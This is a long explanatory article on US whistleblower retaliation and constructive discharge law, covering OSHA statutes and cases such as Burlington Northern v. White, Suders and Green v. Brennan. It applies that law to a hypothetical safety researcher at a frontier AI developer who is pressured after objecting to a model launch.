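# Constructive Retaliation Against Employees Who Report Safety Violations, and Whether It Protects Frontier AI Staff

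## How a US retaliation claim works

In United States employment law, retaliation means punishing an employee for something the law entitles her to do, such as reporting a safety violation. An employer can retaliate by firing her, or by making her job worse until she stops speaking up or leaves. "Constructive retaliation" is a descriptive label for the second kind, whether or not the employee eventually quits. The subject now matters at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, where some employees who worry about safety have signed contracts that limit what they may say and hold much of their pay in company shares.

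In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher at an AI developer objects to the launch of a new model. Soon afterwards her manager takes her off the project, and later tells her she would be happier elsewhere. Nobody fires her or cuts her salary, but she resigns after a few weeks of this treatment.

Suppose she also signed standard agreements when she joined. A non-disclosure agreement forbids her to share the company's confidential information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the company, even if she reveals nothing confidential. Her shares are still vesting, which means she earns full rights to them on a schedule. She may therefore have a lot to lose by leaving, and by talking about why she left.

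The company may not have broken the law, even though most people would say it treated her badly. The starting position in US law does not favour her.

### At-will employment

The California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024) provides that either side may end a job with no fixed term "at the will of either party". Under this rule, called at-will employment, the researcher can quit at any time without giving a reason, and the company can dismiss her on the same terms. Every US state starts from this rule, although Montana requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period, and an employer and employee can always agree to more protection. A company that may fire someone without a reason may usually reassign her without one too, so unfairness alone gives her no grounds to sue.

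Protection from retaliation is an exception to at-will employment, and the employee must identify a legal basis for it. One basis is a statute that forbids employers to punish a particular kind of complaint. The other is public policy, a rule judges developed that forbids employers to dismiss people in a way that defeats an important law.

In California, a wrongful discharge claim must rest on a fundamental policy that benefits the public and appears in a statute or constitution, as Chief Justice Lucas (1994) wrote for the state's supreme court in *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch, Inc.* Claimants have typically refused to break a statute, done something a statute required, exercised a statutory right, or reported a breach of a statute of public importance. James Turner, a manager at a beer distributor, had complained about many things, including the company's use of refrigerated trucks and its employment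 of staff members' relatives. These were at most breaches of company policy, and the court held that the tort of wrongful discharge does not exist to enforce an employer's internal rules.

If a researcher at an AI developer objects that a launch violates the company's own safety policy, a court applying *Turner* would ask which statute or constitutional provision supports that policy.

### The elements of a claim

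The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, handles complaints under most of these statutes. It investigates retaliation complaints about aviation, nuclear power, food and securities fraud as well as unsafe workplaces. OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) gives the same four elements for all 25 statutes: protected activity, the employer's knowledge of it, an adverse action, and a causal link between the complaint and the action.

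OSHA's *Retaliation*, a page on the agency's website, gives an example with all four elements of a claim. A worker tells her employer that she has called OSHA about a fire hazard. A few days later she asks to swap a shift, which the workplace allows, and the employer refuses but still lets her colleagues swap theirs. The call was protected activity, the employer knew about it, and the refusal was an adverse action. The timing and the different treatment of her colleagues both suggest that the call was the reason for the refusal. If it was, the employer broke the law merely by refusing a shift swap.

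The researcher's case is messier at nearly every step.

**Protected activity** is a complaint, report or refusal that a particular statute or public policy shields from retaliation. It need not involve a regulator, and OSHA's manual for its investigators counts a report to a supervisor. Under most of the statutes, the employee can be wrong, as long as she believed reasonably and in good faith that she was reporting a violation. But her belief must concern something that a law addresses. Suppose the researcher wrote to her managers, "This model is dangerous and we should not ship it." That sentence doesn't refer to any law, and whether the rest of her email did can matter a great deal to a retaliation claim.

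**Employer knowledge** is usually easy to show for someone who complained to her own boss. Someone who made or influenced the decision against her must have known about the complaint or suspected it. Investigators may also infer this. If a complaint concerns the only lathe in a plant, for example, the employer can guess that the only lathe operator made it. A company can still be liable when the senior executive who made the decision had never heard of the complaint. If a lower-level supervisor recommended the punishment because of the complaint, OSHA attributes that supervisor's knowledge and motive to the executive. Lawyers call this the cat's paw theory. It would matter if our researcher had gone to a regulator in confidence and a director several levels up had then approved her transfer.

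An **adverse action** is employer conduct serious enough to support a retaliation claim under the applicable law. For the statutes it enforces, OSHA asks whether the conduct could dissuade a reasonable employee from complaining, which is close to what courts mean by "materially adverse". Its examples include threats, intimidation and changes in duties. A transfer may also qualify, and investigators look for signs such as lower pay, a longer commute, less interesting work and fewer chances of promotion or training. The researcher kept her pay, but whether she was worse off in other ways depends on what she did before and what the company gave her to do afterwards. The remark that she would be happier elsewhere could be taken as a threat or as clumsy career advice.

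Employers tend to dispute the **causal link**, which OSHA calls "nexus", by giving another reason for the transfer, such as a reorganisation or the employee being hard to work with. Employees rarely have a memo admitting the real motive, so they rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a short gap between complaint and punishment, a manager's new hostility, gentler treatment of colleagues who kept quiet, or explanations that keep changing.

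The claim fails if any one of these elements is missing. OSHA's investigators should dismiss a complaint unless they have evidence of each, and courts work in much the same way. In 1984, Turner reported sales practices he believed were illegal. He received a poor performance rating in December 1988 and resigned the following month, saying the company had harassed him into leaving. The court rejected his claim for two reasons, either of which would have been enough. His working conditions had not been bad enough to force anyone out, and no evidence linked the 1988 rating to complaints he had made four years earlier.

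Another judge, Justice Mosk, disagreed about the causal link and thought a jury should have decided it. But he still voted against Turner because he agreed about the working conditions.

Besides the four elements, an employee should also consider the **remedy**, which is not part of proving the violation but determines whether a successful claim is worthwhile. According to OSHA's *How to File a Whistleblower Complaint*, the agency can require an employer to restore a successful complainant's job, earnings and benefits. That suits someone the company fired. The researcher resigned, so she may have to show that the company was really responsible for her resignation before she can recover the salary she gave up. She also may not want the job back. She may want the shares that had not vested when she left, or the freedom to explain publicly why she left, and it is not clear that a law built around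 lost wages will give her those.

### A patchwork of statutes and deadlines

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has tended to add protection one industry or one problem at a time, and the states have added their own, including California's SB 53, which deals with frontier AI developers. Two employees who suffer the same treatment can therefore have quite different rights, depending on what they complained about and whom they worked for.

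OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) makes the differences easy to see. Compare section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the basic federal protection for complaints about workplace safety, with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report securities fraud and some related offences:

| | Section 11(c) | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Private-sector employers in general | Public companies, certain affiliates, credit-rating organisations and their contractors |
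| Deadline for complaining to OSHA | 30 days | 180 days |
| Causal test | "But for": the employer would not have acted without the complaint | Contributing factor: the complaint played some part in the decision |
| Route to a hearing | The Secretary of Labor decides whether to sue in federal court | An administrative law judge; the employee may go to federal court if the department has made no final decision after 180 days |
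| Punitive damages | Yes | No |

The 30-day limit is short, and it runs from when the employer takes the adverse action and tells the employee about it. For example, the researcher's manager might move her off the project on 10 March, make the remark about being happier elsewhere on 24 March, and receive her resignation on 20 April. If section 11(c) applied to her and she complained to OSHA on the day she resigned, she would be 11 days too late to challenge the transfer on its own. Under a statute with a 180-day limit, she would have until 6 September.

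An employee who misses a deadline may still be able to bring a claim. Under the OSHA manual, when separate acts add up to a hostile work environment, a complaint is on time if it meets the deadline for any one of them. The agency may also extend the deadline for someone who was too ill to file or whose employer hid what it had done. Still, an employee who waits to see whether things improve, as a sensible person might, can lose part of her claim.

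A claim can also end at intake. Since March 2026, a directive has allowed OSHA staff to close some complaints based on the paperwork alone. *Whistleblower Complaint Intake Closure Procedures* (Keith, 2026) adopts the directive for Alaska's state agency as well. Staff may close a complaint if no OSHA statute covers it, if it is late with no apparent excuse, or if it describes a safety problem but no retaliation. The employee then has 15 days to object. An AI researcher's complaint could be closed this way if she described her fears about the model but left out what her manager did to her.

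Employees can also bring retaliation claims outside OSHA. The National Labor Relations Board, a separate federal agency, protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, with or without a union, and allows six months to file a charge. A claim based on public policy goes to court, with a time limit set by state law. While an employee pursues a claim in the wrong place, the deadlines elsewhere keep running unless a rule pauses them.

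### The status of "constructive retaliation"

"Constructive retaliation" is not a settled legal doctrine, and the researcher could not simply file a claim under that name. The OSHA manual's list of 21 adverse actions does not use the term. Courts refer to "adverse action" and to "constructive discharge", a resignation the law treats as a dismissal because working conditions had become intolerable. The term "constructive retaliation" combines two questions that judges treat separately. One is whether pressure on an employee is actionable even if she stays. The other is whether her resignation can count as a dismissal if she leaves.

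An employee who proves constructive discharge must still show that the discharge was unlawful. The law treats the resignation as a firing, and in an at-will system a firing is usually lawful. In Lucas's words, constructive discharge alone is "neither a tort nor a breach of contract". Courts in other states agree. In a former employee's case against Hawkeye Steel, Justice Lavorato held that an at-will employee in Iowa cannot sue for constructive discharge alone. Maine's highest court reached the same conclusion in *Levesque v. Androscoggin County*, as summarised by Justia. A jury had already rejected the employee's retaliation claim, which left her with no unlawful reason for her forced resignation.

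The statutes are not always explicit about resignations. The False Claims Act, which concerns fraud against the federal government, forbids employers to discharge, demote, suspend, threaten or harass a whistleblower. Its text does not mention constructive discharge, as National Law Review's *Constructive Discharge Actionable Under False Claims Act Whistleblower Protection Law* points out, but a federal appeals court held that the Act covers it.

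An employee can also win a claim over pressure that stops short of discharge. In New Jersey, an employee named Seddon sued the chemical company DuPont under the state's whistleblower statute. According to the New Jersey Courts' account, DuPont had made him work twelve-hour shifts in isolation; he saw a therapist and a psychiatrist, took six months' leave, and then retired on a disability pension. DuPont argued that he could not recover lost pay because it had never dismissed him and he had not claimed constructive discharge. The state's supreme court disagreed. As the employment-law firm Littler (2011) summarised the ruling, an employee can recover lost wages without any kind of discharge if he engaged in protected activity and the employer's retaliation caused a disability that left him unable to work.

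That condition is hard to meet, and it comes from one state's statute. But because of it, the researcher's lawyer should plead the transfer and the remark as separate wrongs rather than rely only on the resignation.

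## When pressure on an employee counts as an adverse action

To judge the researcher's transfer, US courts would probably start from a test set in a dispute over a forklift job. Sheila White was the only woman in the track maintenance department of Burlington Northern's railway yard in Tennessee. The company had hired her to replace parts of the track, cut brush and clear spilt cargo, but her main job soon became driving the forklift. In September 1997 she complained that her supervisor kept telling her women should not work in the department. The company suspended him for ten days. The manager who told White about the suspension also told her he was moving her from the forklift to ordinary track work.

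White complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints. In December she complained again, saying that the manager was monitoring her. A few days after that complaint was sent to him, he suspended her without pay for insubordination. The company's grievance procedure cleared her, and she got back pay for the 37 days she missed. A jury found that both the reassignment and the suspension were retaliation, and awarded her $43,500.

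### The reasonable worker test

Burlington argued on appeal that neither action had harmed White enough to count as retaliation, but it did not dispute its motive. White had sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans several kinds of employment discrimination and separately bans retaliation against people who complain about them. Appeals courts disagreed about how serious the retaliation had to be, and two of them counted only major decisions such as firing, promotion and pay.

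In *Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway Co. v. White* (2006), Justice Breyer, writing for eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices, held that to count as retaliation, an employer's action must be "materially adverse", meaning that it might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from complaining. The harm doesn't have to occur at work. One of Breyer's examples was an employer that filed false criminal charges against a former employee who had complained.

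"Materially" excludes petty slights and bad manners, and "reasonable" excludes the reactions of an unusually sensitive person. Circumstances also matter. A new work schedule might merely inconvenience most people but cause serious hardship for a mother of young children. A supervisor can normally leave an employee out of a lunch without breaking the law, but excluding her from a weekly training lunch that helps her career could well be retaliation.

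Burlington argued that reassigning White from forklift driving to track work could not be retaliation because both were in the same job description. Breyer disagreed, because almost every job includes some tasks that are worse than others, and giving an employee more of the bad ones is an obvious way to discourage her. The jury had heard that track work was dirtier and more tiring, that the forklift job required more qualifications, and that White's male colleagues resented her for having it. During her suspension, White and her family went without her income over Christmas, not knowing whether she would ever go back to work. Many people would keep quiet to avoid that, even if the company paid them in the end.

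The researcher's lawyer would look for the same kind of evidence, such as whether other researchers compete for places on the project she lost, and whether that project takes more skill than her new work or leads to promotion. The company could argue that her title and salary had not changed, but Burlington made much the same argument and lost.

Justice Alito agreed that White should win but thought the new test would cause practical problems, partly because judges would have to consider how serious the original discrimination had been. A similar problem could arise with safety complaints. Someone who believes a model could help terrorists build a weapon has a strong reason to speak up whatever the consequences for her, so her employer might argue that losing a project would never have stopped her. Breyer's reply to Alito helps answer that argument, because he said judges should assess the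 act of retaliation rather than the wrong the employee complained about.

### From discrimination to safety complaints

White had complained about sex discrimination, but safety complaints usually fall under other statutes. Under many of those that OSHA handles, a dissatisfied party can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge and then appeal to the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board. The Board had already used the *Burlington Northern* test in aviation, nuclear and securities cases before it first explained why in detail in *Melton v. Yellow Transportation, Inc.* (2008).

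Ronald Melton drove lorries between Nashville and Jackson, Mississippi. One Sunday in May 2004 his 6 a.m. trip was delayed, and shortly after noon he was still waiting at home with an eight- or nine-hour drive ahead of him. He called the dispatcher to say he would be too tired to make the trip. Melton had just come back from a ten-day holiday, and a manager suspected that he wanted a few more days off. The manager sent him a warning letter for using fatigue as an excuse to avoid work.

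The warning letter didn't affect Melton's pay or hours, but it made him easier to punish, because for most offences Yellow could suspend or dismiss a driver only if it had given him a written warning in the previous six months. Yellow removed the letter from his file that December.

All three members of the Board's panel agreed that the letter was not an adverse action, but they disagreed about the test. Judge Beyer wanted to keep the Board's older rule, which required an employee to show a tangible consequence for her job. The trucking statute forbids discrimination "regarding pay, terms, or privileges of employment", while the part of Title VII that Breyer had interpreted contains no such limit. Judge Transue and Chief Judge Douglass thought *Burlington Northern* should apply to the trucking statute and to every other whistleblower statute the department adjudicates. According to the U.S.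 Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ STAA Whistleblower Digest*, they reasoned that these laws exist to protect the public by encouraging employees to report problems, so it makes sense to ask whether the employer's conduct would deter them.

The majority also thought the new test would change little, since the Board had always tried to separate real harm from everyday annoyances. That is probably why it could adopt a test based on deterrence and still rule against Melton. The result is debatable, because a driver who knows his next offence could get him suspended might well hesitate to call in tired.

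### Warnings and threats after Melton

The Board soon became more generous to employees. In *Williams v. American Airlines*, a 2010 case under the aviation whistleblower statute, it held that an adverse action need only be "more than trivial", either by itself or together with other deliberate acts by the employer. The Board relied on a regulation that forbids employers to "intimidate, threaten, restrain, coerce" a whistleblower. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Decisions of the Administrative Review Board* (2017), it now presumes that a written warning or counselling session is adverse in any of three situations:

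- the employer treats it as discipline, by policy or in practice
- the employer routinely uses it as the first step towards harsher discipline
- it refers to possible discipline, openly or by implication

Melton's letter seems to meet the last condition easily, since it threatened him with "more severe disciplinary action". He had taken his case to a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, in *Ronald Melton v. DOL* (2010). The Employment Law Group, a firm that represents whistleblowers, notes that in *Williams* the Board rejected that court's holding. The Board thought it irrelevant whether an employer's policies let staff appeal against a warning, because many at-will employees cannot even appeal against a suspension. In 2011 it added that *Melton* might no longer be binding in trucking cases, because new regulations gave the statute a broader meaning.

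The Board later extended *Williams* to railway workers. In one of those cases it held that when an employer dismisses, disciplines or threatens to discipline someone, there is no need to ask whether this would deter anyone else. In another, *Stallard v. Norfolk Southern*, a worker had reported a back injury, and his doctor mistakenly ticked a box indicating that it had happened at home. The company sent him a letter scheduling a formal hearing into whether he had lied. It kept the hearing scheduled after learning of the mistake, but eventually cancelled it. Although the letter never mentioned discipline, the Board thought that a reasonable person could find it materially adverse, and sent the case back to the judge who had dismissed it.

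Federal courts have not all followed the Board. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* describes three decisions that are hard to reconcile:

- In 2006 a federal judge in Georgia held that "the mere threat of termination" is not an adverse action, although Sarbanes-Oxley itself forbids employers to threaten whistleblowers. An executive had sent an email telling staff to lay the employee off, but nobody did.
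- In 2008 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the *Burlington Northern* test to Sarbanes-Oxley.
- In 2012 a federal judge in northern California applied the Board's "more than trivial" rule to two Wells Fargo bankers who had reported colleagues for opening accounts without customers' permission. One banker's suspension and poor reviews were enough to count, but she lost anyway, because the bank showed that it would have dismissed her regardless.

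An employer can sometimes avoid a finding of adverse action by quickly reversing what it did. In 2007, the Board found no adverse action where an airline fired a pilot who had refused to fly, but told him within two days that he still had his job and made sure he lost no money. The Board reasoned that his colleagues would conclude that management respected people who cared about safety. It decided the case before *Williams* and might be less lenient now.

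### California's test

Several leading AI developers are in California, where the state's supreme court had already chosen a different test. In *Yanowitz v. L'Oréal USA* (2005), Elysa Yanowitz, a regional sales manager, said a male executive had ordered her to fire a saleswoman he considered insufficiently attractive. She kept asking him for a better reason and never fired the saleswoman. She alleged that her superiors, who had thought highly of her, then asked her subordinates for complaints about her, criticised her in front of them and refused to discuss the criticism with her. She went on stress leave and did not come back.

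California's supreme court rejected a lower court's test, which asked whether this treatment would deter employees from complaining. It held that under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, the employer's conduct must materially affect the terms, conditions or privileges of employment. At first this standard seems worse for employees than the *Burlington Northern* test, since an employer can frighten people without changing anything about their jobs.

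But the court interpreted "terms, conditions or privileges" broadly, to include treatment reasonably likely to damage an employee's performance or prospects of promotion. A judge may consider a whole course of conduct, even if no single act would be enough. The court also let Yanowitz rely on acts that would otherwise have been too old, because they belonged to the same campaign, and it allowed her claim to go forward. California courts have since used the same test under the state's general whistleblower statute.

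The choice of law affects how the researcher's lawyer should present the facts. In a federal case, the lawyer might emphasise how the transfer and the remark about being happier elsewhere would look to a colleague thinking of complaining. In California, it would be better to show how they affected her work and career when combined with anything else her manager did.

### Why Muldrow did not replace the retaliation test

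The US Supreme Court considered job transfers again in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024). Jatonya Muldrow, a police sergeant, said that her department had moved her out of its intelligence division because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost her regular weekday schedule, her unmarked car and some interesting work. Lower courts rejected her discrimination claim because they did not think the harm was significant. The Supreme Court sent the case back. It held that someone who alleges discrimination in a transfer must show some harm to an identifiable term or condition of her job, but that the harm need not be significant.

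That ruling did not change the test for retaliation under Title VII. The statute's discrimination and retaliation provisions differ in wording and purpose. An employer should not treat women worse than men even in small ways, so a small harm is enough for a discrimination claim. The ban on retaliation exists so that people feel able to complain, and an act too minor to deter anyone does not interfere with that. The same transfer could therefore count as discrimination but not as retaliation.

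*Muldrow* may still help some safety whistleblowers. Beyer demanded a tangible consequence because the trucking statute in *Melton* has wording close to Title VII's ban on discrimination. After *Muldrow*, an employee could make the same comparison to argue that similar wording now requires only "some harm". The argument is plausible, but courts have not settled it.

### Retaliatory hostile work environment

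A retaliatory hostile work environment is a pattern of harassment, provoked by protected activity, that is severe or pervasive enough to change an employee's working conditions. Unlike a transfer or suspension, which is a single adverse act, it may consist of incidents that are too small to support a claim on their own.

The Fifth Circuit's *Williams v. Administrative Review Board* (2004) shows how such a claim works and how an employer can defeat it. (This Williams had nothing to do with American Airlines.) He and five colleagues took apart old nuclear weapons at the Pantex plant in Texas. They raised safety concerns about the procedure and about another team, and management agreed with many of their concerns. The other team resented this, and the hostility grew until one of its members had a confrontation with Williams in March 1996. Later, most of the conflict was with supervisors.

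The court held that employees could sue over a hostile work environment under the nuclear whistleblower statute even if their employer had taken no separate action against them. It saw no legal difference between bullying someone because of his race and bullying him to suppress the truth about unsafe work on nuclear weapons, since the aim in both cases was to drive him out. The judges had noticed that the statute's wording seemed to require an adverse action and invited both sides to argue the point, but neither did, so the court decided it with little opposition.

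The technicians still lost. When there is no separate adverse action, an employer can avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employees unreasonably failed to use the help available. Pantex had a reporting programme outside the normal chain of command, which the technicians did not use for the first month. When managers learned of the hostility, they investigated, stopped work on the weapon, gave everyone forty hours of teamwork training and reviewed the procedure line by line.

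An AI developer with a staffed internal hotline could try the same defence. So a researcher whose colleagues are shunning her should report the shunning as well as her original safety concern, preferably in writing.

The threshold is also high. A federal employee named Skarada complained that his superiors had left him out of meetings, yelled at him three times in a year and subjected him to investigations, but the board that hears federal employees' appeals found that this did not amount to a hostile environment (Government Executive, 2022). In a later case, reproduced by FindLaw, the same board denied an employee named Stern a hearing because the conduct she described fell far short of "severe or pervasive abuse". These decisions would not bind a court in a case against an AI company, because federal employees have their own whistleblower statute, but they are a fair guide to how much unpleasantness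 judges expect employees to tolerate.

### Seven kinds of pressure at an AI developer

No court appears to have applied these rules to a safety researcher at a frontier developer, so the ratings below are inferred from cases about railway workers, bankers and nuclear staff. They assume that the researcher's complaint was protected and that it caused the treatment, both of which she would have to prove.

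| Pressure | Federal safety statutes | California |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of dismissal | Strong before the Board, less certain in federal court | Weak unless it affects her work |
| Removal from a project | Strong if the new work is clearly worse | Strong if it harms her prospects |
| Smaller equity grant | Strong if the difference is substantial | Strong if the difference is substantial |
| Performance plan | Strong if it can lead to dismissal | Fairly strong |
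| Loss of computing resources | Unsettled | Unsettled, but promising if she can no longer do her job |
| Exclusion from meetings | Weak unless the meetings matter to her job | Weak alone, useful as part of a pattern |
| Advice to leave | Weak unless it implies a threat | Weak alone, useful as part of a pattern |

A threat of dismissal, such as "Drop this or you're out", is the kind of statement that the Board's recent decisions cover. It would frighten most people, and it might frighten an AI researcher more if losing her job also meant losing unvested shares. Since the test concerns a reasonable person in her position, her lawyer should explain what she stood to lose. A judge who agreed with the Georgia decision would also want to see that the company had taken some action beyond the threat.

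White's case is the closest precedent for removal from a project, but the reason for a move and the work that follows it can change the result. In a Sarbanes-Oxley case against Hewlett-Packard, the company moved an employee and about thirty others to a new section during a restructuring. His pay stayed the same and he could still do his work, and the administrative law judge found no adverse action. The judge did find that a later transfer to an entirely new position was an adverse action. If a developer dissolved a whole safety team after one member complained, it would cite the first ruling. If it moved only that employee, from testing dangerous capabilities to writing documentation, she would have a much stronger case.

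**Smaller equity grant.** OSHA lists reducing or changing pay as an adverse action, and shares are a large part of many AI employees' pay. A company might say that the researcher had no right to a new grant because grants are discretionary. The Secretary of Labor rejected a similar argument in 1990, after a trucking company refused to pay drivers for time they had lost in bad weather. The judge had reasoned that withholding money the drivers were not entitled to could not be an adverse action. The Secretary held that it could, and that the employer's reason for withholding the money was a separate question. Knowing what comparable colleagues received would still help the researcher.

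The filing deadlines apply here too. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions* records that in June 2026 the Board dismissed a finance executive's Clean Air Act claim over a reduced bonus because he had not filed it within 30 days of learning about the reduction.

**Performance plan.** A performance improvement plan sets targets that an employee must meet by a certain date, often under threat of dismissal. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Retaliation*, a guide from a firm that represents whistleblowers, counts a plan as retaliation if it lays the groundwork for firing the employee later. That fits the Board's decisions on warnings, and OSHA also lists false accusations of poor performance as retaliation. Older decisions are less favourable to employees. A 2001 ruling in the U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* held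 that a bad evaluation is not adverse unless it has some tangible effect on the job, so a plan with a deadline and a threat of dismissal is easier to challenge than a bad review alone.

Treating the loss of computing resources as an adverse action has no close precedent. A researcher who studies large models needs time on expensive chips, and without it she may keep her title and salary but have no work to do. The Board held in 2003 that taking away an employee's duties can be actionable if it has tangible effects, and taking away the means to perform them looks much the same. Such claims are difficult because everyone at an AI developer wants more computing power, and most requests probably fail for ordinary reasons. A cut from 500 chips to 450 would be trivial in most projects, but a cut to zero while the rest of her team kept theirs should count as an adverse action under either test.

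OSHA gives leaving employees out of important meetings as an example of subtle retaliation, but a claim can fail if the meetings weren't important to the employee's job. Skarada lost partly because he did not show that the meetings were a key part of his job. A nuclear worker at the Tennessee Valley Authority lost a similar claim in 2007, when the Board found that he had attended the meetings relevant to his work and that a delay in adding him to email lists was reasonable. A researcher excluded from meetings where the company decides whether a model is safe to release has a good argument if reviewing releases is her job, but probably not if she used to attend out of interest.

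**Advice to leave**, such as "You'd be happier elsewhere," is the weakest item on the list and may even be kind. The same words mean something else if the manager has just started a performance plan, or has said them to two other people who complained and then lost their jobs. The Board counts implied threats of discipline in a warning or counselling session, so the employee should write down exactly what the manager said and when.

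These forms of pressure often occur together. A researcher who loses her project in March, her computing budget in April and part of her equity in May can challenge each loss and also argue that they form one campaign.

### Claims by employees who stay

White, who never resigned, won because her reassignment and suspension were unlawful in themselves. She did not have to meet the much harder standard for constructive discharge, which requires an employee to prove that the job had become unbearable.

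Williams, the technician at Pantex, tried and failed to prove constructive discharge. He walked out after a supervisor became furious with him for talking to a government representative about a crushed detonator cable. The plant manager wrote to ask him to reconsider and offered to discuss his grievances. The Fifth Circuit held that constructive discharge requires worse conditions than a hostile environment does, and that Williams could reasonably have dealt with the incident without resigning. His conditions had been improving for weeks, which made it harder to argue that he had no choice.

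Staying also has practical advantages. The researcher keeps her salary, her shares usually continue to vest, and she can see how the company treats colleagues who did not complain. If the company later dismisses her, she can challenge that too.

A claim over a transfer may not be worth much money, though, if her pay never changed. She would also have to keep working for the people she was accusing, which not everyone can stand for long.

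## When a resignation counts as a dismissal

If an employee resigns because she can no longer bear to work for the people she has accused, she will usually struggle to recover the pay she gave up, unless a court decides that her employer effectively dismissed her.

### The federal test

The leading case on constructive discharge began at a police barracks in Pennsylvania, where Nancy Drew Suders started work as a communications operator in March 1998. By her account, which the state police disputed, three male supervisors sexually harassed her until she left that August. They also told her several times that she had failed a computer exam. She found her exam papers in a drawer, concluded nobody had sent them for marking, and took them. Her supervisors dusted the drawer with a powder that turns hands blue, caught her trying to put the papers back, and arrested her for theft. She then resigned,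 and the police never charged her.

A resignation counts as a dismissal if working conditions were so bad that a reasonable person in the employee's position would have felt forced to leave. Justice Ginsburg, writing for eight justices of the U.S. Supreme Court, explained this test in *Pennsylvania State Police v. Suders* (2004), which requires that resigning was a "fitting response" to the conditions. The test is objective, so an employee cannot meet it just by proving that she was miserable, because a reasonable person might have put up with the same treatment.

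Ginsburg also cited an appeals court's view that someone who complains of "ordinary" discrimination should stay in her job while she seeks a remedy. An employee who proves constructive discharge can recover whatever a dismissed employee could, including pay lost after resigning and sometimes future pay. The justices sent Suders's case back to the lower courts without deciding whether she had proved constructive discharge.

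The justices took the case to decide when an employer can defeat such a claim by pointing to a complaints procedure that the employee failed to use, much as Pantex did against the nuclear technicians. Ginsburg held that an employer cannot use this defence when the employee quits in reasonable response to an official act, such as a humiliating demotion or an extreme pay cut.

One of her examples resembles the AI researcher's situation. A court employee had complained that the judge she worked for was sexually harassing her. The presiding judge transferred her to another judge, told her that her first six months there would probably be "hell", and said it was in her "best interest to resign". Because the transfer was an official act, the employer could not use the defence. If courts apply the same rule to safety complaints, an AI company could not use its internal hotline to defeat the claim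 of a researcher who had reasonably quit over a transfer. The researcher would still have to show that the transfer had made her job intolerable.

### The resignation and the filing deadline

Marvin Green, a postmaster in Colorado, had worked for the US Postal Service for 35 years when he complained that it had refused him a promotion because he was black. His supervisors then accused him of deliberately delaying the mail, which is a crime. They kept warning him about criminal charges even after investigators had told them there was nothing more to investigate. On 16 December 2009 he signed an agreement that the Postal Service would not pursue charges and that he would either retire or take a job that paid much less in Wamsutter, Wyoming, a town of 451 people. He handed in his retirement papers on 9 February 2010 and reported a constructive discharge on 22 March.

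Green had 45 days to report it. He did so 96 days after signing the agreement and 41 days after resigning, so he met the deadline only if it ran from his resignation.

In *Green v. Brennan* (2016), Justice Sotomayor held for the U.S. Supreme Court that the time limit for suing over a constructive discharge runs from the resignation. The claim requires both discrimination that would make a reasonable person feel compelled to resign and an actual resignation. An employee who has not resigned cannot yet sue, so it would be odd if her time to sue were already running out. Sotomayor also thought that an employee might have good reasons to put up with intolerable treatment for a while, such as needing to save money first or, for a teacher, wanting to finish the school year.

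The time limit starts when the employee gives notice, not on her last day at work. The Supreme Court left the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to decide when Green gave notice. The Tenth Circuit (2016) chose 9 February and revived his claim.

The ruling could help the researcher, who lost her project on 10 March and resigned on 20 April. Under a 30-day limit, she would have had until 9 April to challenge the transfer on its own, but until 20 May to claim constructive discharge. *Green* interpreted a regulation on discrimination complaints by federal employees, but it relied on the ordinary rule for legal deadlines, so its reasoning should also apply to most whistleblower statutes.

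Waiting would be risky for her, though. Justice Alito, who agreed for different reasons that Green should win, pointed out that an employee who relies on the later deadline and then fails to prove constructive discharge may lose everything, because her other claims will have expired. Sotomayor also wrote that the employee must show that the intolerable conditions caused her to resign. If the researcher stays for eight months until a block of shares vests and leaves the next day, the company can argue that her conditions were bearable and that she timed her departure to get the shares.

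### California's stricter rule

California has a similar objective test, but it also requires proof of what the employer knew. In *Turner*, Chief Justice Lucas held that the employer must have intentionally created the intolerable conditions or knowingly allowed them. The conditions must also have been so bad when the employee resigned that a reasonable employer would realise that a reasonable person would have to leave.

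Lower courts in California had let employees win if their employer merely should have known about the conditions. Lucas thought this gave employees too little reason to speak up before suing. His rule normally requires an employee to tell someone in authority, so that the employer has a chance to fix the conditions. Justice Kennard objected that a company could discourage complaints and then plead ignorance. Lucas replied that this was unlikely, and that an employer could not protect itself by deliberately ignoring an intolerable situation.

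The rule would be only a minor obstacle for the AI researcher if her own manager was responsible for the treatment, because supervisors' knowledge counts as the company's knowledge. It could defeat the claim of an employee whose colleagues had shunned her without any supervisor noticing.

Lucas also made it clear that an employee cannot simply "quit and sue". She must usually show unusually severe treatment or a continuous pattern of it, and a poor performance rating or a demotion is not enough by itself, even with a pay cut. Occasionally a single incident is enough. According to the state's model jury instruction, reproduced by Justia, examples include a violent crime against the employee and an ultimatum that she commit a crime.

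Turner resigned after a poor rating that he could not link to his complaints, and his case fell far short of this standard. The company had moved him to another job in 1985 with the same salary and level of responsibility. Almost all his ratings between 1984 and 1987 were good. When supervisors gave him the poor one, they cited several incidents that he said they should have raised earlier, and he handed in his resignation six days later. Even if the criticism was unfair, a reasonable person would probably have contested it and stayed.

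A jury found that the Aro Corporation had constructively discharged a worker named Gibson and discriminated against him because of his age. A California appeals court reduced the punitive damages but otherwise upheld the verdict. The state's supreme court then ordered the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Turner*. In *Gibson v. Aro Corp.* (1995), Justice Woods reversed the verdict because Gibson could not prove constructive discharge under the new test.

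### The employer's intent and motive

Some judges would go further than Lucas and ask whether the employer wanted the employee to leave. Justice Thomas, dissenting in *Suders*, pointed out that constructive discharge began in the 1930s, when the National Labor Relations Board used it against employers who made union supporters' jobs unbearable to get rid of them. He argued that a forced resignation resembles a firing only if the employer took some official action and meant the employee to quit, and that otherwise it is just a severe case of harassment.

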